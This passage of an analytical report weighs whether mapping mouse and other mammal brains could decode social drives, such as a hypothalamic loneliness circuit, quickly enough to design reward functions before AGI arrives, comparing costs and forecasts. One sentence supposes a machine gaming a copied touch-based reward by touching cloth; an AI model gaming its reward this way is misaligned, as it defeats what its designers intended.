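Counting errors are a less convincing explanation, because two groups got similar results with different methods. Yao and colleagues also found that the time of day mostly didn't change their clusters. But both atlases define cell types by gene activity. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* that existing atlases did not combine gene activity with the cells' shape and electrical behaviour.

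The boundary between the subsystems is also unclear. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, but Yao and colleagues found that neurons in part of the amygdala closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus. Chen and Macosko list the thalamus among the most diverse regions, while Yao and colleagues place it among the less complex ones.

More importantly, counting cell types can't show whether a region learns from scratch. Two computer chips made of identical transistors can have different fixed functions, so a cortex with few cell types could still contain a lot of innate wiring. The hypothalamus, meanwhile, changes with experience, and Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of its drives. The atlases make Byrnes's division more plausible by showing that evolution put many specialised parts where he expects innate rules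 to be, but they don't test his claim about the cortex.

### How one laboratory decoded loneliness

Work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard illustrates what it takes to understand one drive. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues asked whether mice need company in roughly the way they need food.

Liu and colleagues first studied behaviour in adult sister mice that had shared a cage. They kept each mouse alone for up to five days, then put two together for ten minutes. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent in contact afterwards. The effect levelled off after five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need for contact. Isolated mice did not become more anxious or more interested in objects, so the effect was specific to company. The study used females because isolated males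 tend to fight or mate when they meet.

The strength of the effect varied widely among six strains of mice. The FVB strain reacted most, but FVB mice go blind, which might have explained their strong reaction. Liu and colleagues therefore tested FVB mice with restored sight and found the same reaction. They did most of the later experiments on FVB mice and repeated several on a strain that reacted more moderately.

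Next they looked for the cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus that other researchers had already linked to social behaviour. They made its neurons produce a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and watched them through an implanted lens while the mice moved freely. One group of neurons was active when a mouse was alone, stopped as soon as a companion arrived and became active again when the companion left. A separate group did the opposite. According to an earlier preprint, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, the isolation neurons made up about 26 per cent of the neurons that responded.

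To control these neurons, Liu and colleagues had to identify their cell types. They compared a gene that switches on in recently active neurons with the marker genes in their laboratory's existing cell atlas. The isolation neurons matched one excitatory type, and most of the reunion neurons matched one inhibitory type. The match was imperfect. When they recorded only from cells with the best marker gene, about two-thirds of the responsive cells behaved like isolation neurons.

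They could then switch the cells on and off with optogenetics, which uses an added gene to make neurons respond to light from an optical fibre. The main results were:

- When they switched on the isolation neurons of mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. Longer stimulation beforehand produced a larger rebound.
- Mice avoided a chamber where light activated these neurons, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant.
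- When they silenced the isolation neurons, mice that had been alone sought less contact.
- When they activated the reunion neurons, isolated mice sought less contact, and the mice preferred the chamber where this happened.
- When they silenced the reunion neurons, the mice did not seek more contact, as a simple model would predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that they had missed some of the cells or that the brain has other ways to end the need.

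The researchers also traced where the isolation neurons send their signals. Stimulating the branch to the lateral habenula, an area involved in unpleasant emotion, made mice avoid a place but did not make them more sociable. Stimulating the branch to the arcuate nucleus, which controls appetite, made them eat less but did not make them avoid a place or become more sociable. Oxytocin neurons in a third area increased the later rebound. So "loneliness" in a mouse consists of at least three effects that an experimenter can produce separately.

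The last experiments tested which senses a mouse uses to detect company. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider became as lonely as mice in separate cages. Mice that could not detect certain pheromones behaved normally. But a drug that dulled touch made isolated mice take longer to be satisfied, and mice born without some of their touch neurons showed a weaker rebound.

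Liu and colleagues then gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips through it, the mice sought less contact with others; a bare tunnel had no such effect. The cloth inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons. The more moderate strain showed no preference for the cloth, so touch may matter less to those mice.

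### What the decoded circuit contains

A rough formula for these findings would be:

```
change in need per hour = rise * (1 - touch) * (ceiling - need)
                          - fall * touch * need
reward = comfort * touch - distress * need
```

Here "touch" is 1 in company and 0 alone. Because an hour of company removes about five days' worth of need, "fall" should be roughly 120 times as large as "rise". The experiments also support the signs in the reward line, since mice avoid activity in the isolation neurons and prefer activity in the reunion neurons. But they don't give values for "comfort" and "distress", which a designer would need to decide how much hunger or danger an animal should put up with for company. The formula also omits the effect on appetite.

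These findings explain a lot about one social drive and support Byrnes's claim that the hypothalamus contains such drives. They also show why copying one uncritically would be a mistake. A crude touch signal was good enough for animals that evolved without cloth tunnels, but a clever machine with the same reward could satisfy its need for company by touching soft cloth.

The circuit is also much simpler than the one Byrnes needs for compassion, because it responds to the mouse's own situation and requires no signal about another animal's feelings. Humans can feel lonely in a crowd, or less lonely after a phone call, so the human version would have to respond to learned concepts, perhaps through thought assessors. The mouse experiments did not test responses to learned concepts.

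The paper has 18 authors from several laboratories. Besides comparing six strains, they engineered mice to make particular cells visible or controllable, and they bred one line with FVB mice for more than nine generations. At about ten weeks a generation, that takes close to two years, although other experiments could continue meanwhile. They also relied on earlier work, including the atlas and a 2016 study by other researchers that linked dopamine neurons in the brainstem to social isolation. A funder should therefore expect one drive to take a team several years, even with a good starting point. Several laboratories could work on different drives at once, but that helps only if somebody knows which drives matter.

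### Mating, birdsong and fruit flies

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk also correctly credits David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech with a circuit for mating, but it is only partly right to place the circuit in "a different set of hypothalamus neurons". Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, found that the sexual drive starts in the hypothalamus but the key neurons for combining it with touch are in the thalamus, a relay area above the hypothalamus.

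When Salay and colleagues stimulated certain hypothalamic neurons in a male mouse, he sang. If he touched something of a suitable size, he also mounted it, whether it was a female, another male, a toy mouse or a ball. He still did this in the dark and without whiskers, but not when his face was numbed. To find where the brain combines drive and touch, the researchers held mice still, brought objects to them with a robotic arm and recorded from 2,300 neurons in nine regions. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40 per cent of neurons fired more when drive and touch came together than for either alone, compared with about 5 to 15 per cent in the other regions.

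Many of the thalamic neurons did more than add their two inputs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stimulating the drive alone adds 3 spikes a second to a neuron's firing and touch alone adds 5. If the neuron simply added them, both together would give 8. On the index Salay and colleagues used, that sum would score zero, and a response of 16, double the sum, would score 100. About 70 per cent of the combining neurons scored above zero. A reward designer may therefore have to multiply a drive by its trigger or use one to gate the other, and a weighted list of drives would not capture that interaction.

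Byrnes's formula for compassion multiplies its terms, so the result is encouraging for that general form. It doesn't confirm the formula, because the circuit controls when a male mounts, and a signal that triggers an action isn't necessarily a reward.

Birdsong provides better evidence that the brain can calculate reward from something learned. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and practises until its own song matches. Marblestone reports that dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note comes closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a memory and on the social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. Marblestone suggests that the bird has something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches. That is a reasonable guess, but a different mechanism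 for comparing sounds would produce the same dopamine signals.

The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. Marblestone takes this as a hint that brains have long trained many separate assessors. The finding fits badly with the idea that dopamine broadcasts one number for overall reward, but signals that train separate associations are very different from an innate circuit for friendship.

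### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome might speed up this work, since it would show at once which neurons connect the hypothalamus to the dopamine system. Liu and colleagues had to find such connections one population at a time, using viruses that spread from neuron to neuron. But wiring alone doesn't determine what a circuit does.

A small difference in the strength of the connections can change the result completely. For her Caltech thesis, Mengyu Liu (2024), who did not work on the loneliness study, recorded from neurons in the hypothalamus of female mice during mating. She found that their combined activity behaved like a line attractor, a system that can hold its position anywhere along a line. The position represented how sexually aroused the female was, and it could persist without a constant stimulus.

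A simple model shows why this is hard to read from a map. Suppose that a group of neurons loses its activity with a time constant of 0.1 seconds but also excites itself with strength w, where w is less than 1. Its activity then fades with a time constant of:

0.1 / (1 − w) seconds

To use illustrative numbers, the time constant is 1 second when the connection strength w is 0.9, 10 seconds when it is 0.99, and 100 seconds when it is 0.999. The same wiring could therefore support a brief reaction or a lasting mood, depending on the connection strength. Strengths of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one per cent, and the size of a synapse is too rough a guide to its strength to tell them apart.

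Neurons also communicate through neuropeptides, small proteins that can act on cells with which they have no synapse. In Yao and colleagues' atlas, about 79 per cent of clusters use at least one neuropeptide gene. Mapping serotonin neurons only by that label would also miss much of what they do, because 19 of the 20 serotonin clusters also appear able to release glutamate (the brain's main excitatory transmitter), GABA (its main inhibitory transmitter) or both.

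Some of a drive's memory may be held inside neurons rather than in signals between them. Meck's *Brain Circuitry That Motivates Mating in Mice Identified* reports that a brief encounter with a female raises a male mouse's interest in mating for tens of minutes, which the researchers attribute to a lasting chemical signal, cAMP, inside hypothalamic dopamine neurons. The review *Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies* describes models in which a lasting state needs both self-excitation and slow chemical signals, though the evidence is still thin.

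The sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, can also mislead. The hypothalamic neurons that Salay and colleagues stimulated are inhibitory, yet they mostly excited the combining neurons, because they inhibit other inhibitory neurons that would otherwise hold the combining neurons back. A good map would show this arrangement, but someone would still have to record from the cells to know that it matters.

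These are reasons to combine a map with other data rather than do without one, because a recording from a few thousand neurons can't show which connections produced the activity.

### From data to a reward function

The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues proposes to infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, structure and recordings. Each source has a characteristic gap.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour by searching for one that would make an animal's recorded choices sensible. Many reward functions fit the same choices. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, such as a preference for simple rewards, and those assumptions partly determine the answer.

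A mouse that enters a cloth tunnel might like the touch, the warmth or the shelter. These explanations are hard to tell apart from a video of the mouse entering, but experiments can narrow them down. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice made more trips through the tunnel but did not stay inside for longer, which favours touch.

Mapping the connections between neurons helps narrow down what the reward could depend on. Liu and colleagues found that the reunion neurons connect to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, and they measured dopamine release when mice met again. A researcher could trace such connections backwards from the dopamine neurons to the cells that detect touch, which would give a list of candidate inputs but wouldn't show how the brain combines them.

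Recordings of dopamine seem to offer the reward itself, but in the standard theory dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, or how much better things turned out than expected:

error = reward + expected future reward after the event − expected future reward before it

To find the reward, a researcher has to know what the mouse expected both before and after the event. Suppose the dopamine signal at a reunion shows an error of 0.3. If the mouse expected 0.6 before and 0.4 after, the reward was 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5. If it expected 0.2 before and 0.6 after, the same error would imply a reward of −0.1. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the usual discount for later rewards. The fly's 20 kinds of dopamine neuron make this harder, since each kind could have its own error and expectations.

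Using all three together should work better than using any one alone. Structure could supply the candidate inputs, recordings could rule out many formulas, and the animal's choices could test those that remain. Nobody has done the whole process for a social drive in a mammal. The loneliness circuit would be a sensible place to try because its cells, main trigger and effects on behaviour are already known. A funder could reasonably ask for a formula that predicts what a mouse will give up for company before paying to decode anything more complicated.

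### From mice to people

Some researchers doubt that emotions have dedicated circuits. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs an emotion such as fear from more general ingredients, including learned concepts. If she is right, a search for the innate circuit behind shame might find nothing.

Part of this dispute is about words. Cornelius Gross, who studies fear circuits in mice, told Cashin-Garbutt (2018), in *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour*, that strictly speaking only humans have emotions, because an emotion has to be conscious and reportable. He prefers to talk about internal states in animals. Byrnes's theory needs innate signals that affect reward, but it is compatible with people using learned concepts to build the feeling of shame around those signals. Wei, Talwar and Lin (2021), in *Neural circuits of social behaviors*, take a similar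 middle position. They describe mating, fighting and parenting as products of hardwired, dedicated circuits, but say that an animal's readiness for each varies greatly with experience and internal state. None of this settles whether shame or admiration has its own innate signal, and evidence about fighting in mice is weak support for the idea that they do.

Research on prairie voles provides a more concrete warning. The voles form lasting pair bonds, and scientists long thought these bonds required oxytocin acting on its receptor. The review *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* describes the receptor as part of a hub that coordinates several brain regions when voles mate. But in 2023, researchers reported that voles born without the receptor still formed pair bonds.

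A brain that develops without the receptor may compensate, whereas blocking the receptor in an adult leaves no time for that. Alternatively, several mechanisms may normally produce attachment together. *Sexual coordination in a whole-brain map of prairie vole pair bonding* gives some support to the second explanation, since it describes a brain-wide network that changes as the pair goes from mating to bonding and then to maintaining the bond. Either way, the drive is still real and probably innate. But anyone who had written "oxytocin receptor" into a formula for attachment would have mistaken one part for the whole, and researchers could make the same mistake with the loneliness neurons.

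There is also evidence that the cortex does more than Byrnes's scheme suggests. Researchers at Rockefeller University found a circuit, which Neuroscience News describes as cortical, that makes female mice seek males when oxytocin and ovarian hormones stimulate it. The same circuit makes males less interested in mating. The circuit looks at least partly innate because it has opposite effects in the two sexes, though Byrnes could answer that the cortex learned this role under the influence of subcortical signals. A project that studied only the hypothalamus would have missed this circuit.

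Human drives are difficult to study directly. In a 2018 interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Gross said that the hypothalamus is too small to show up readily in functional magnetic resonance imaging, the standard way to watch human brain activity. He also said that the field was a long way from applying its results to people, and that even in mice the usual tools switch whole groups of cells on or off, which in effect breaks the circuit. Scanners have improved since then, but none can separate two kinds of neuron that sit next to each other.

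Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in a patient's brain to treat an illness, which occasionally provides evidence about the human circuits. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Shame is the kind of complex social emotion that critics would expect to find in the cortex. These cases show that activity in or near the stimulated areas can trigger the feeling, but not that these areas determine when a person should feel it. The current may also reach fibres that only pass through.

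How much of the mouse work applies to humans depends partly on how fast the Steering Subsystem evolves. Yao and colleagues suggest that the cell types in the lower part of the brain are ancient and have changed little, which would make mice a good guide to the human circuits. Chen and Macosko emphasise that evolution keeps adding new types there, even in the midbrain. If they are right, some human social drives may depend on cells that mice don't have.

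Another limit is that researchers can study a drive in mice only if the animals' behaviour clearly shows it, as it does for hunger, mating and the need for company. Byrnes attributes much of human norm-following to Approval Reward, but researchers would have to show that mice care what other mice think of them before they could study that drive in mice.

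## What brain mapping costs and whether it would finish in time

A wiring map of a whole brain would include all the drive circuits, even those nobody has thought to look for, whereas separate experiments cover one drive at a time. Marblestone made this case to Patel. For example, neuroscientists don't know how many kinds of signal the Steering Subsystem sends, and he thinks finding out through separate experiments would take extremely long. Researchers could use a map to decide where to look, though it wouldn't show what every circuit does. But funding a map is risky because nobody has finished one for any mammal, and AGI may arrive before anyone does.

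### A plan for five brains

The most concrete proposal is the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, which Marblestone and Andrew Payne described in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, published in August 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They want the US Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. Of the $150 million total, about $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would cover staff, supplies, computing and upkeep of the data.

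A focused research organisation would do the work. This is a non-profit start-up that hires a full-time team for one project and closes when the project ends. Convergent Research, which Marblestone co-founded, pioneered the model. Its organisations include E11 Bio, a brain-mapping laboratory that Payne leads. Most of the low estimates of what mapping would cost come from these two men and their colleagues, who know the technology well but also want funding for it.

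The team would map a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Marblestone and Payne chose the animals for their different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are territorial and closer to primates, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. If the vole's reward circuits contained a connection that the mouse's lacked, that connection might be the basis of pair bonding. But with only one vole, researchers couldn't tell whether the difference was typical of the species or particular to that animal, so they would still have to test the connection's role in living animals.

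Suppose that the work began in January 2027, which would require a very quick decision by Congress or a private donor. The schedule would then be:

| Year | Ends | What the team would deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2027 | Working microscopes and a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | December 2028 | A complete male mouse map, with cell types and main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | December 2029 | Labelled reward circuits and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
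| 4 | December 2030 | Maps of the three other species, and a public event where alignment researchers search them for steering circuits |
| 5 | December 2031 | Final versions of all the data, and a facility open to outside users |

The schedule has no date for the female mouse. It also allows only a year for the three other species, although a tree shrew's brain is several times the size of a mouse's.

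No funder appears to have taken up the plan. When Patel asked in 2025 who would pay for this kind of mapping, Marblestone called the funding "very TBD" and said philanthropists had supported E11 Bio so far. He mentioned a National Science Foundation call for "Tech Labs" as one way to combine public and private money. A large award under that call would change what a private grant could add, so a donor should check the awards before giving.

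The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also pays for mapping technology. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* describes an expected ten-year programme, with an application deadline in February 2027. Alignment funders are therefore not the only possible source of money for better mapping methods, though a medical funder has no particular reason to start with the circuits behind social drives.

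### How to map a brain with a light microscope

Until recently, a complete wiring map required electron microscopes. Researchers cut the brain into extremely thin slices, imaged each one and followed every neuron through the stack of grey images. If they lost or damaged a few slices, they could no longer follow the neurons that ran through them.

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses cheaper light microscopes and in effect gives each neuron its own colour. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe a trial on part of a mouse's hippocampus. The method works like this:

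1. The researchers inject the living brain with a mixture of harmless viruses, each of which carries the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Every neuron picks up a random few of the viruses and fills with the matching proteins. The combination is the neuron's barcode.
2. They slice the brain and soak the slices in a gel, much like the absorbent material in nappies. The gel swells and stretches the tissue to five times its original width, so that a light microscope can show details as small as a synapse.
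3. They add antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes and stick to particular tags, take images, wash the antibodies off and start again with the next set. Seven rounds covered the 18 tags and five proteins that mark synapses.
4. A program decides which points in the images belong to the same neuron. This is called segmentation, and PRISM bases it on both the neuron's shape and its barcode.
5. Human proofreaders correct the mistakes. The program may have split one neuron into several pieces or merged two neurons into one.

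With 18 tags, there are 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes. Each tag reached only about a fifth of the cells, so some barcodes are more likely than others, and Payne and colleagues estimate that this brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so on average about 700 would share each barcode. This is a problem only where two neurons with the same barcode run close together, but in a whole brain that would happen often. Payne and colleagues hope to double the number of tags to 36, which would allow about 69 billion barcodes, far more than the number of neurons.

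### Which step costs the most

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what a mouse map would take with electron microscopes. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, breaks the estimate down by step:

| Step | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $300 million |
| Aligning the images and segmentation | 2 years | $800 million |
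| Proofreading | 7 to 15 years | $7 billion to $21 billion |

Some steps can overlap, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives Wellcome's total as up to 17 years. Payne attributes more than 95 per cent of the cost to proofreading. These figures put the share between 86 and 95 per cent, which doesn't weaken his point. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years and calls for a large reduction before anyone attempts a whole mouse.

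Marblestone and Payne now say that a mouse map could soon cost about $30 million, which is also their total budget divided by five brains. By Payne's 2024 estimates, the first map would cost more. He expected light microscopes to cut imaging costs to a tenth and better software to cut segmentation costs by a factor of 10 to 100. Applying those reductions to the figures in the table gives $30 million for imaging and $8 million to $80 million for segmentation. The total is $38 million to $110 million, excluding the cost of correcting errors.

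Overall, he forecast that costs would fall at least 100-fold, which would bring a mouse map to between $80 million and $220 million. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects a cost of $100 million, which is in that range. Payne did suggest that later maps might cost tens of millions, or even $10 million, once somebody had paid for the development and the microscopes. So $30 million is more believable as the cost of a later map than of the first.

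Data storage is another problem. Payne estimated that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, several times the budget for all five brains. The team would have to compress the images as they came off the microscopes, and it couldn't recover the originals if it later found that the software had discarded something important.

### What mappers have achieved

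The largest finished map shows the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain announced it in *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, after a ten-year partnership. According to Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), Google's software did the segmentation, and experts at Janelia, a research campus near Washington, and at Cambridge did the proofreading. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years.

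A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons as the fly, and most of them are longer and more branched. The fly project still gives a useful check on the cost of a mouse. With a working year of 2,000 hours, 44 years comes to about half an hour per neuron. A sample of human cortex took more than 3.5 hours per neuron, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports. The table shows how much labour a mouse would need at each rate:

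| Rate taken from | Time per neuron | Person-years for a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| The male fly map | 0.5 hours | 18,500 |
| The 2023 estimate for a mouse | 2.9 hours | 100,000 |
| The sample of human cortex | 3.5 hours | 122,500 |
| The five-brain budget | 20 seconds | 200 |

The last row is deliberately generous. It assumes that a proofreader costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure) and that the team spends its entire $100 million operations budget on proofreading. To stay within that budget, Marblestone and Payne would need to cut the labour about 500-fold from the 2023 estimate, or about 90-fold from the rate for the fly.

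Costs per neuron lead to a similar conclusion. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and roughly $100 for recent maps of young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. To map one for $30 million, the cost would have to fall to 43 cents per neuron.

The barcodes have so far closed only part of this gap. In the PRISM trial, they let the program follow a neuron eight times as far before making an error. Better segmentation increased the distance fourfold, and an automatic step that joins broken pieces with matching barcodes then doubled it. If proofreading time falls in proportion to the errors, the team still needs about a 60-fold improvement. The comparison is rough, because Payne and colleagues measured the gain against grey images from a light microscope, while the 2023 estimate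 assumed electron microscopes. Tracing software has also improved since then.

The eightfold figure has two limitations. It applies only to neurons that had taken up the tags, and a full map would have to include the others. The trial also covered just 0.01 cubic millimetres (10 million cubic microns), while a mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 50,000 times as large.

The target could still be met. Reading the first human genome cost about $3 billion, and Marblestone told Patel that new chemistry then made sequencing about a million times cheaper in ten years. Brain mapping could improve in a similar way, since barcodes address the most expensive step. But the drop in sequencing costs came after the first genome was finished, while the five-brain plan depends on most of the savings coming before the first mouse brain is mapped.

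### When the results would arrive

NIH's John Ngai told the Simons Foundation (2021) that it would take at least five years for technology to advance enough for scientists to start mapping the mouse brain. Those five years have passed, and the mouse project that Januszewski and Jain list among their next steps covers only a portion of the brain. Wellcome's report recommended a timeline for the mouse of 10 to 15 years from 2023, which would end between 2033 and 2038.

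Payne's forecast is much faster. In December 2024, he predicted a mouse map within five years, on the assumption that E11 Bio could image about ten times as much tissue each year. The time this takes depends heavily on the growth rate:

years needed = log(50,000) / log(growth per year)

If mapping projects grew tenfold a year from the PRISM trial of October 2025, they would reach a whole mouse brain in 4.7 years, in the middle of 2030. Fivefold growth would get there in 2032, and threefold growth in 2035. The five-brain plan would have to grow faster than any of these, because its first-year pilot is a thousand times the size of the PRISM trial and the whole mouse brain comes a year later. A team with $50 million for equipment could scale up imaging that quickly by buying more microscopes, but it couldn't simply buy more accurate software.

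Byrnes once wrote that he was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate brain maps in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that released the first map of an adult fly's brain told him he was wrong. After talking to neuroscientist colleagues, the engineer thought a mouse map in roughly a decade was possible but somewhat optimistic, and that primates would take a few decades. The engineer also expected AGI to arrive well before anyone could emulate a whole brain.

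Byrnes replied that he had called those dates possible but hadn't said he expected them. He agreed that existing methods wouldn't scale without an enormous investment, and was hoping for new ones, especially E11 Bio's barcodes. The barcodes now exist and help, so his reply holds up reasonably well, but his dates look less plausible because no one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain and little more than three years of the 2020s remain.

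After the map is finished, researchers would also have to decode the circuit for a drive, turn the findings into code and test it in an AI. Decoding the loneliness circuit took a large team several years. The two possible schedules here use invented durations for the steps after mapping. The first follows the five-brain plan exactly, then allows two years to decode one social drive and one year to build and test a reward function. In the second, the mouse map arrives at the early end of Wellcome's range, decoding takes four years and design takes two.

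| Result | Everything goes to plan | Mouse map in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| First mouse map | End of 2028 | End of 2033 |
| Labelled reward circuits | End of 2029 | End of 2034 |
| Comparison of all five brains | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
| One social drive decoded | End of 2031 | End of 2038 |
| Reward function tested in an AI | End of 2032 | End of 2040 |

Both timelines depend on decoding starting as soon as the mouse's reward circuits are labeled, without waiting for the other species. Both also cover only one drive, in an animal that may lack some human social instincts.

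### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

| Forecast | What the AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | Work as an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a short conversation test, do well in school-level exams and learn a difficult video game | August 2028 |
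| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour conversation test against suspicious judges, do well in exams and programming, and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Marblestone | Transform the whole future | About 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

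OpenAI announced its target in October 2025 and repeated it in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). *Research acceleration* also says that OpenAI has reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. An automated researcher need not be AGI, but it could bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research. A company's target is also a statement of ambition, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast.

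Metaculus is a website where volunteers predict future events, and its dates are median forecasts from July 2026. An AI system might meet the "weakly general" definition and still be far from dangerous. The definition with the October 2032 date is closer to what a funder should worry about, though its robotics requirement could delay the date without making the AI any less dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panels of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panels forecast dates for AGI on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The institute has warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

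The AI Futures Project's forecasts are at the fast end. The group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI companies automate their own research in 2027. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the tasks become six to eight times longer each year, and AI would progress from day-long tasks to month-long ones in about a year and a half.

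The objection that mapping is too slow is strong if the fast forecasts are right. OpenAI's target date and the first Metaculus date both fall before the plan would finish mapping even one mouse brain. The labelled reward circuits, which matter most for alignment, would come more than a year later. Marblestone conceded to Patel that the research is "not super practical and relevant" in an AI 2027 scenario and would at best slightly change a few things.

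If the median forecast for AGI is October 2032, the plan has slightly less than an even chance of producing a tested reward function before AGI, provided every step stays on schedule. On the slower schedule, it would finish eight years after that median and five years after Marblestone's own date. Only the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panels would leave it a comfortable margin.

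Marblestone responds that nobody should treat the fast forecasts as certain. His own timeline is around ten years, mainly because current AI is so unlike the brain, though he doesn't strongly claim that LLMs can't get there. He also argues that a few billion dollars is little compared with the trillions that companies plan to spend on computer chips. That comparison would persuade a government more than an alignment funder, who would otherwise spend the money on other safety research, not on chips.

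The date that matters is the arrival of brain-like AGI, an AI that learns and plans roughly as the brain does and has an explicit reward function for someone to write. None of these forecasts predicts that date. If LLMs become AGI first, brain-like AGI might come much later or never, so the mapping could finish in time but go unused. But LLMs that can do AI research might also invent a brain-like successor within months, and then the fast forecasts would be about right. Either way, developers need the reward function some time before the AI is dangerous, so that they can test it while they can still correct mistakes.

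### What could change the gap

AI could make mapping faster. Proofreading is largely shape recognition, which software has been getting better at for years. Januszewski and Jain report that adding artificial neurons to the training data made their latest tracing system faster and more accurate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes the bottleneck after imaging as "rapidly falling". This work doesn't require software anywhere near AGI, so much of the benefit could arrive in time.

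Even if proofreading took no time, the 2023 estimate would still include five years of imaging with 20 electron microscopes running day and night. Forty microscopes could finish in two and a half years. Light microscopes may be quicker, but the chemical preparation takes weeks, and each extra round of staining adds microscope time. Decoding a drive also requires experiments on live animals, and the animals' own pace limits how fast those can go. An AI able to plan and interpret those experiments would help, but by then the AI companies would probably be using similar systems to build AGI.

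An international agreement to slow AI down would help more directly. On the first calendar, a delay of a few months beyond October 2032 would leave enough time to finish one tested reward function. On the second, the delay would have to be about eight years, so a pause of several weeks after an accident would make almost no difference.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that investing in emulation (running a copy of a whole brain on a computer) before AGI is probably not cost-effective, because most of the value depends on a global moratorium that gives the technology time to mature. Emulation needs far more than a description of some reward circuits, so this conclusion doesn't apply directly to mapping them. But anyone who expects AGI in the early 2030s and a mouse map after 2033 would be relying on the same kind of moratorium for the map to be finished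 in time.

A third option is to map less of the brain. What Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem makes up under 10 per cent of the human brain and a larger share of the mouse brain, perhaps a fifth. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, a map of that fifth would cost $6 million instead of $30 million, or at least $1.4 billion instead of $7 billion if proofreading gets no cheaper. The smaller map would also leave out most of the Learning Subsystem, whose wiring might help someone build more capable AI.

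The saving in time is smaller than the saving in money. If the volume that E11 Bio can image grows tenfold each year, a fifth of the brain would be ready only about eight months before the whole. With threefold growth, the gap would be about a year and a half. A partial map would also cut through the long fibres that connect the hypothalamus with the amygdala and other areas where Byrnes expects to find thought assessors. Researchers would see a fibre enter the hypothalamus but might not know where it started. They would also miss circuits elsewhere, such as the mating neurons in the thalamus.

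Mapping only part of the brain saves more money in humans than in mice. Marblestone wants maps of a human Steering Subsystem, a whole mouse brain and several other mammals, and thinks a concentrated effort could make real progress for between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. A human brain is about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, so at $30 million per mouse brain, mapping a whole human brain would cost about $30 billion and mapping a tenth of it about $3 billion. A map of the human Steering Subsystem would answer the worry that mice lack the relevant drives, but it would require the price of mapping a mouse brain to fall as promised and would probably take until well into the 2030s.

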